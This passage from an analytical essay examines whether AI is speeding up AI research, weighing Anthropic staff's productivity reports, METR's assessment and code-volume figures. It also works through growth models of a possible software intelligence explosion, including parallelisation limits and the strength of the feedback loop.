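METR called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people gave them with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own past research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan raised a similar doubt about an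 earlier model, for which the heaviest users of AI had reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In wunan's view, people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

Even an honest and careful estimate of how long work would have taken without AI can be misleading. Suppose a researcher would have written one script by hand to analyse an experiment, but with AI she gets twelve, each of which examines the results in a different way. If asked how long all this would have taken her without AI, she can truthfully say 12 times as long. But if the first script already answered her question, the other eleven taught her little, and she would never have spent her own time on them.

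A stricter definition avoids this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim that a Mythos model had raised productivity fourfold. Under its definition, the claim is true if Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The post's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much. If so, many staff must have meant something weaker when they answered.

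Cotra takes the figure of 12 more seriously, because she arrives at a similar number by another route. She starts from the doubling of overall progress and works backwards:

- Part of progress comes from larger training runs, which AI hasn't accelerated. Software progress must therefore have sped up by more than a factor of 2, perhaps 2.5 to 3. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
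- Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally in a Cobb–Douglas formula, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, which gives 4 to 9.
- Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. After several months, it takes still more labour to maintain the new pace, so she raises the figure to about 10.

She stresses that a tenfold uplift of this kind is worth far more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues. It is as if everyone at the company lived ten days for each day that passes outside.

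METR's uncertainty makes the agreement between 10 and 12 less impressive. If half of progress comes from compute growth, an overall speedup of 1.3 needs software progress to be 1.6 times as fast, which takes only about 2.6 times the labour. An overall speedup of 3 needs software progress to be five times as fast, which takes 25 times the labour. Both labour figures leave out the third step, which would raise them. Staff reports of 3, 12 or 25 would all have fitted within METR's range, so the match with 12 is a weak check on it.

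### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's shared programs as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

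Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies about researchers. He assumed that a line of code is as good and does as much as one written before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had raised researcher uplift above 2. He presents this as his own opinion. Others at METR disagree with it, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

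A simple example shows how to infer a researcher's total output from an increase in her code. Suppose she spends half her time on coding and half on everything else, and her output follows a Cobb–Douglas formula with those shares as exponents. If she produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, she gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. If coding takes only a third of her time, she gets twice as much done. If instead each project needs a fixed amount of code and she uses eight times as much, she must be completing eight times as many projects.

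The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If AI systems use twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase is fourfold, and the researcher who spends half her time on coding gets only twice as much done. If they use four times as many, she gets only 1.4 times as much done. The count also includes code for tools that people would once have managed without. A company can check whether AI-written code is wordier than code written by people, but it is harder to tell how much of the extra code was worth writing.

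Kwa's estimate is still a useful rough lower bound if you accept his assumption, and it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. But it covers only what one researcher gets done, not the time her projects then spend waiting for chips.

### If a 12-fold uplift gave a doubling

If both headline figures are right, and a researcher uplift of 12 has produced a progress multiplier of 2, then the effect of a much larger uplift depends on which formula connects uplift to the progress multiplier.

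Under Amdahl's law, with a share p of the process running 12 times faster:

2 = 1/((1 − p) + p/12)

Solving this gives p ≈ 0.545. The other 45 per cent limits the overall speedup to 1/0.455, or 2.2. Anthropic would already be close to that limit, and even infinitely fast researchers would add only another 10 per cent to its pace. Since the uplift of 12 is supposed to cover everything researchers do, that 45 per cent would have to be something else, such as waiting for experiments to run.

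Under a power law, the multiplier is the uplift raised to a fixed power a. Here 12^a = 2, so a is about 0.28. The multiplier has no ceiling, but it grows slowly. An uplift of 1,000 gives a multiplier of about 7, and making progress 1,000 times faster would require an uplift of about 57 billion.

The first row of the table shows this case, and the others change one of the two inputs.

| Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier | Ceiling under Amdahl's law | Multiplier from a 1,000-fold uplift under a power law |
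|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 3.7 | 21 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 190 |

The second row uses the multiplier implied by METR's guess that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration. The third can represent METR's upper figure, or software progress alone if half of overall progress comes from growth in training compute. The fourth uses the uplift staff reported for Mythos 5. It may be the fairer comparison, because the models METR measured came from research done weeks or months before the latest polls.

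For a given multiplier on overall progress, a *smaller* true uplift in individual work strengthens the case for expecting a very large speedup. If staff exaggerate and the real uplift is 2.5, most of it has reached overall progress and the bottlenecks have hardly begun to matter. If the real uplift is 12, most of it has not reached overall progress. Sceptics of a very large speedup who dismiss the staff reports as inflated therefore give up some of the best evidence that something is holding research back.

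The uplift figure of 12 is too weak to support either conclusion, and a single pair of figures can't show which formula is right, because each has one free parameter and can be fitted to the pair exactly. The earlier reports don't help much. At an uplift of 6, Amdahl's law with the same p gives a multiplier of 1.8 and the power law gives 1.6. If uplift doubled again to 24, they would give 2.1 and 2.4. METR's interval for the index is wide enough to contain all four multipliers. At an uplift of 100, the predictions would be 2.2 and 3.6, a difference that an assessment like METR's might detect.

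## How large a speedup do the growth models allow?

The formulas that convert researcher uplift into a progress multiplier apply only to a single moment. Faster progress produces better AI researchers, so the uplift changes from month to month. Growth models describe how this feedback loop develops over time. Economists developed them to explain how technology keeps advancing when each new idea takes more work than the last, and forecasters have adapted them to AI research.

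### The growth equation

In a common version, S is the level of AI software, L is research labour, and software grows at the rate

g = cL^p/S^β

As in Tadepalli's model, β measures how much harder ideas become to find. The exponent p measures how strongly progress responds to labour, after allowing for duplicated work and the lack of extra chips. If p is 0.3, doubling labour makes software progress only 1.23 times as fast. The constant c covers everything else, including experiment compute.

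Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour on the same chips. L is then proportional to S, and with a new constant k the growth rate becomes

g = kS^(p − β)

On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if p is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as the ratio r = p/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1, the extra labour from each doubling just offsets the greater difficulty of the next.

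Suppose that software has been doubling every three months and that full automation makes this eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes 11.4 days. If p is 0.3 and r never changes, later doublings take this long:

| r | 1st doubling | 6th | 11th | 21st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.4 days | 23 days | 46 days | 183 days |
| 1 | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| 1.2 | 11.4 days | 9.6 days | 8.1 days | 5.7 days |
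| 2.4 | 11.4 days | 6.2 days | 3.4 days | 1 day |

When r is 1.2, progress accelerates very gradually. After 20 doublings, the software is a million times better but improves only twice as fast as at the start. Going from 8 times the old pace to 1,000 times would take 139 doublings, an improvement by a factor of about 10^42. If r is 0.6 and a company's research starts out 32 times faster, its progress never accelerates, but for a while it is faster than in the case where r is 1.2.

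### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Five months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated how far the acceleration would go.

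Their simulation starts from the situation in Forethought's interviews, with 30 fast-thinking AI copies in place of each researcher, but compute then stays constant. No task is left to people, unlike in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden drew four inputs at random from these ranges, many times over:

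| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In each run, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can't improve any further. A doubling here means any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Recent doublings have taken an estimated three months each. Training efficiency alone doubles more slowly, every six months, because more efficient training also makes each researcher more capable, and that gain isn't counted in training efficiency.

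The estimate of r starts from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because better training also yields more capable models, and then to 4 for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The range for r is therefore wide, which makes acceleration only somewhat more likely than not.

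The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. They put a lifetime of human learning at about 10^24 calculations and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Allowing for error, AI training could become between 100 and a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They also list ways to do better than the brain, such as better lessons, more of them, and learning rules that biology can't use. They estimate that these could add another 4 to 14 factors of ten, but lower the 14 to 10 because some gains may overlap. For comparison, the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose about 100-fold in three years.

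AI made more than three years of overall progress within one year in 57 per cent of the simulations, and more than ten years of progress in 18 per cent. (Forethought rounds these figures to 60 and 20 per cent.) It made more than three years of progress within four months in 41 per cent of the simulations, and more than ten in 12 per cent. Ten years of progress in one year is an average speedup of 10 times, and ten years in four months is an average of 30 times. The forecasters roughly calculate about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the one in AI 2027.

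### How high the pace peaks

These averages are a poor guide to the top speed, because the amount of software progress left also limits them. No simulated company has more than 16 years of progress left at the recent pace, so none can average more than 16 times that pace over a year, however fast it moves in its best week.

The equations also determine the peak. Software doubles four times a year and supplies half of recent progress, so a year of overall progress is worth eight doublings and the median distance of 11 years is worth 88. The next table keeps the other three inputs at their medians and varies r:

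| r at the start | Peak pace of software progress | Peak pace of overall progress | Overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8, at the start | 4 | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | about 11 | about 5 | about 4 years |
| 2.4 | about 450 | about 225 | about 10 years |
| 3.6 | about 7,000 | about 3,500 | almost 11 years |

Raising r from 2.4 to 3.6 hardly changes the first year's total but makes the peak about 15 times as high. In the last row, overall progress stays above 1,000 times its recent pace for less than a day. Across the full ranges of all four inputs, the chance of ever passing 1,000 times the recent pace is very roughly one in ten.

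The high peaks are also the model's least robust results. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden assume the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. This barely changes the yearly results, but with r at 3.6 it lowers the peak for software from about 7,000 to about 2,500.

All these speeds are measured against the recent past. AI 2027's progress multiplier instead compares progress with what people would make without AI at the same stage, when their progress would be slow. In this model, the software multiplier starts at 8 and grows by a factor of 2^p with each doubling, whatever the value of r. It passes 1,000 after 23 doublings, which take about seven months with the median inputs. Software is then improving only about nine times as fast as it did before automation.

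So a thousandfold multiplier is common in this model by one definition and rare by the other. The difference in definitions accounts for much of the apparent gap between AI 2027's multiplier of 2,000 and Forethought's average of 10. It also weakens some of the objections based on waiting times. After those seven months, a year's worth of unaided progress would improve software only about as much as three or four days of progress did in the recent past, and such a small step might not need a long training run or months of recordings.

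By that point, however, the company has about ten million times as much research labour as when it automated, or an equivalent gain in the labour's quality. The multiplier of 1,000 depends on each doubling of labour speeding up research by the same proportion as the first. The equation also sets σ, the elasticity between labour and compute, to 1, which excludes the ceilings that a lower value would produce.

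### Labour that can't all work at once

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra labour can't keep speeding up research indefinitely. He asks us to imagine a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join its staff, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds.

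How much labour a project can use depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools that let people or AI systems divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. If P is the most labour that the company can use at once, the effective amount is whichever is smaller, L or P. The growth equation becomes

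g = c × min(L, P)^p/S^β

If P keeps up with L, nothing changes. If P grows more slowly than L but still fast enough, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

Suppose that the limit applies from the start and that P grows as S^q, so q = 1 means that usable labour doubles whenever software does. Progress then accelerates only if q exceeds 1/r. Usable labour therefore has to grow by at least 78 per cent with each doubling of software if r is 1.2, but by only 34 per cent if r is 2.4. If r is 2.4 and usable labour grows by 62 per cent, software progress still accelerates, but its peak pace falls from about 450 times the recent pace to under 30 times.

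The effect on the multiplier is just as large. If a company could never use more than 1,000 times the labour it had when it automated, the software multiplier in the median case would stop rising at about 64.

Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, and faster thinking partly avoids it. In Forethought's equation, software progress is 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, but 5.5 times as fast with researchers who think 30 times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't cause researchers to duplicate each other's work. But thinking faster doesn't by itself shorten a training run.

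Much of the extra labour would probably come from running more copies of the AI. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective training compute would allow about 1,000 times as many copies, each considerably more capable but thinking only four times as fast. If the company couldn't use the extra copies, it would have to make up for them with faster thinking and better judgement.

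Trammell accepts that AI systems could greatly raise P in a single jump, because they could develop research taste much faster than people do and they share code and experiment logs without years of training. Developers might also make a group of AI systems more varied than any human team, though at present such groups are much less varied. To illustrate the value of variety, he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

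Nobody has measured how fast P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Developers could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. This experiment would be much cheaper than most that could settle the dispute about compute.

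### The time from one generation to the next

Even well-coordinated researchers need time to turn one generation of AI into the next. If r stayed at 2.4 and software had no limit, the doublings in the earlier example would shorten so much that infinitely many would fit into 100 days. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) shows that this kind of growth, called a singularity, requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero. If every generation takes at least a week, capability stays finite on every date, no matter how quickly the improvements grow.

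Ord also describes a kind of growth that the usual equation leaves out. If capability's percentage growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of capability, capability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. So a model of AI research can have explosive growth without a singularity.

A multiplier of 1,000 doesn't require a singularity, and a minimum generation time doesn't rule it out. If each generation took a week, it would have to bring 19 years' worth of unaided progress. That may be possible if unaided progress over those 19 years would be small, as in the median simulation, but it is much harder to believe if it would match the progress of the last 19 years.

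### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Davidson and Houlden start from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation could already sustain an acceleration. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

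- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to triple every year, so the return is 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency. When efficiency doubles, a model gains about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The response of research effort to capability, meaning how much more research gets done for each extra point.

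If each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15 per cent more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Staff at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop has 0.56 of the strength it needs.

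Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also covers only labour. If labour and compute matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the strength falls to 0.28. On the other hand, the 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI became much more useful, so the latest points were probably worth more than the first.

The return to research matters as much as the productivity figure. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and one of them reverses the conclusion. This table keeps the figure of 9 per cent per point throughout:

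| Efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows each year by | Gain needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% | 0.38 |

The tenfold estimate covers every kind of algorithmic improvement, while the threefold estimate covers only pre-training. The last row is an illustration, but effort may well be growing faster than it used to. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore a reasonable central guess, but better data could easily overturn it.

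A loop that passes 1 may later fall below it. For example, if AI can improve only one of two procedures that each use half of the training compute, Amdahl's law limits the gain in efficiency to a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary periods above 1 growth spurts. They also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. On fixed hardware, capability would then stop rising however good the algorithms became. A milder version of this limit is plausible, since much past progress came from methods that work best at large scale. But researchers may have found so many of these methods because they expected to have more chips every year.

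Revenue could strengthen the loop, since better AI earns money that buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration because it works more slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is a different forecast from one in which research speeds up a thousandfold within months on the chips a company already has.

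### Naam's lower estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 in the units used above. He still expects very rapid progress, and superhuman performance in areas where computers can check the results, such as formal mathematics. But he doesn't expect runaway acceleration without a major conceptual advance.

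Part of his evidence is that AI systems can do only short research tasks without help. At OpenAI, they completed unaided 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was much the same in July as over the first seven months of 2026. Scores on general benchmarks suggest that the company's model at the time should have managed tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. AI 2027 implied about 11 hours by then, 44 times as long.

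Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't the same. The comparison is good evidence that AI is far from doing a whole research project alone. It is weaker evidence about how strong the loop is today, because a system that needs a correction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day.

If Cunningham and colleagues' other figures are kept, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that AI had increased research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. The difference between their estimate and his could therefore come largely from how much one trusts what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity.

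### What the November figures add

The November assessment of Anthropic can be used to check these estimates. Staff there reported that their uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. If those reports are right and measure research effort, the loop has passed the threshold as long as the newer model scores less than 4.5 points higher on Epoch's index. If labour is only half of research effort, the newer model's lead has to be less than about 2.3 points. But METR called these polls very weak evidence.

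METR's estimate of the company's progress allows an independent check. Suppose that people and new chips improve AI by one unit. The improvement makes AI better at research, which adds G units, where G is the strength of the feedback loop. Those units add another G², and so on. If G is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − G). In this simple model, where software and training compute each supply half of progress, that total is also the eventual multiplier on overall progress.

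| Estimate | Strength of the loop (G) | Eventual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, if labour is half of research effort | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| METR's doubling, with 80 per cent of the increase due to AI | 0.41 | 1.7 |

METR's central estimate lies between the others and is higher than Naam's. Its full range for the acceleration, 1.1 to 2.9 times, corresponds to a loop strength of 0.07 to 0.52, so Naam could still be right. The calculation probably understates the present strength, because a loop that strengthened this summer would not have had its full effect by October. Even a loop whose strength had just passed 1 would produce only a small acceleration at first.

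Under the formula, a loop whose G stays below 1 can sustain a multiplier of 1,000 only if G is 0.999. In practice, a speedup that large requires G to stay above 1 for some time.

After the assessment, Lifland and his co-forecasters moved their expected date for full automation back to 2027. The pace after automation is a separate matter because it depends on r and how much labour can work at once.

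Measurements of research taste are more relevant to what happens after automation. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time the best models save through their choice of experiments. They found that this saving, expressed as a compute multiplier, doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index. The AI Futures Model had assumed that a doubling takes about 8 points. With the new figure, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research uplift come faster than the last in 88 per cent of the model's simulations, up from 51 per cent.

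Better research taste also adds a second channel to the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because it gets more out of every experiment. A doubling every 4.6 points is almost exactly the 15 per cent per point that their condition requires. But the gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. If AI directed every experiment and experiments took half the budget, taste would supply about half of what the condition requires. The 88 per cent figure also depends on the unmeasured parts of research taste improving as fast as the part that Jaffe and Sherburn tested on small problems.
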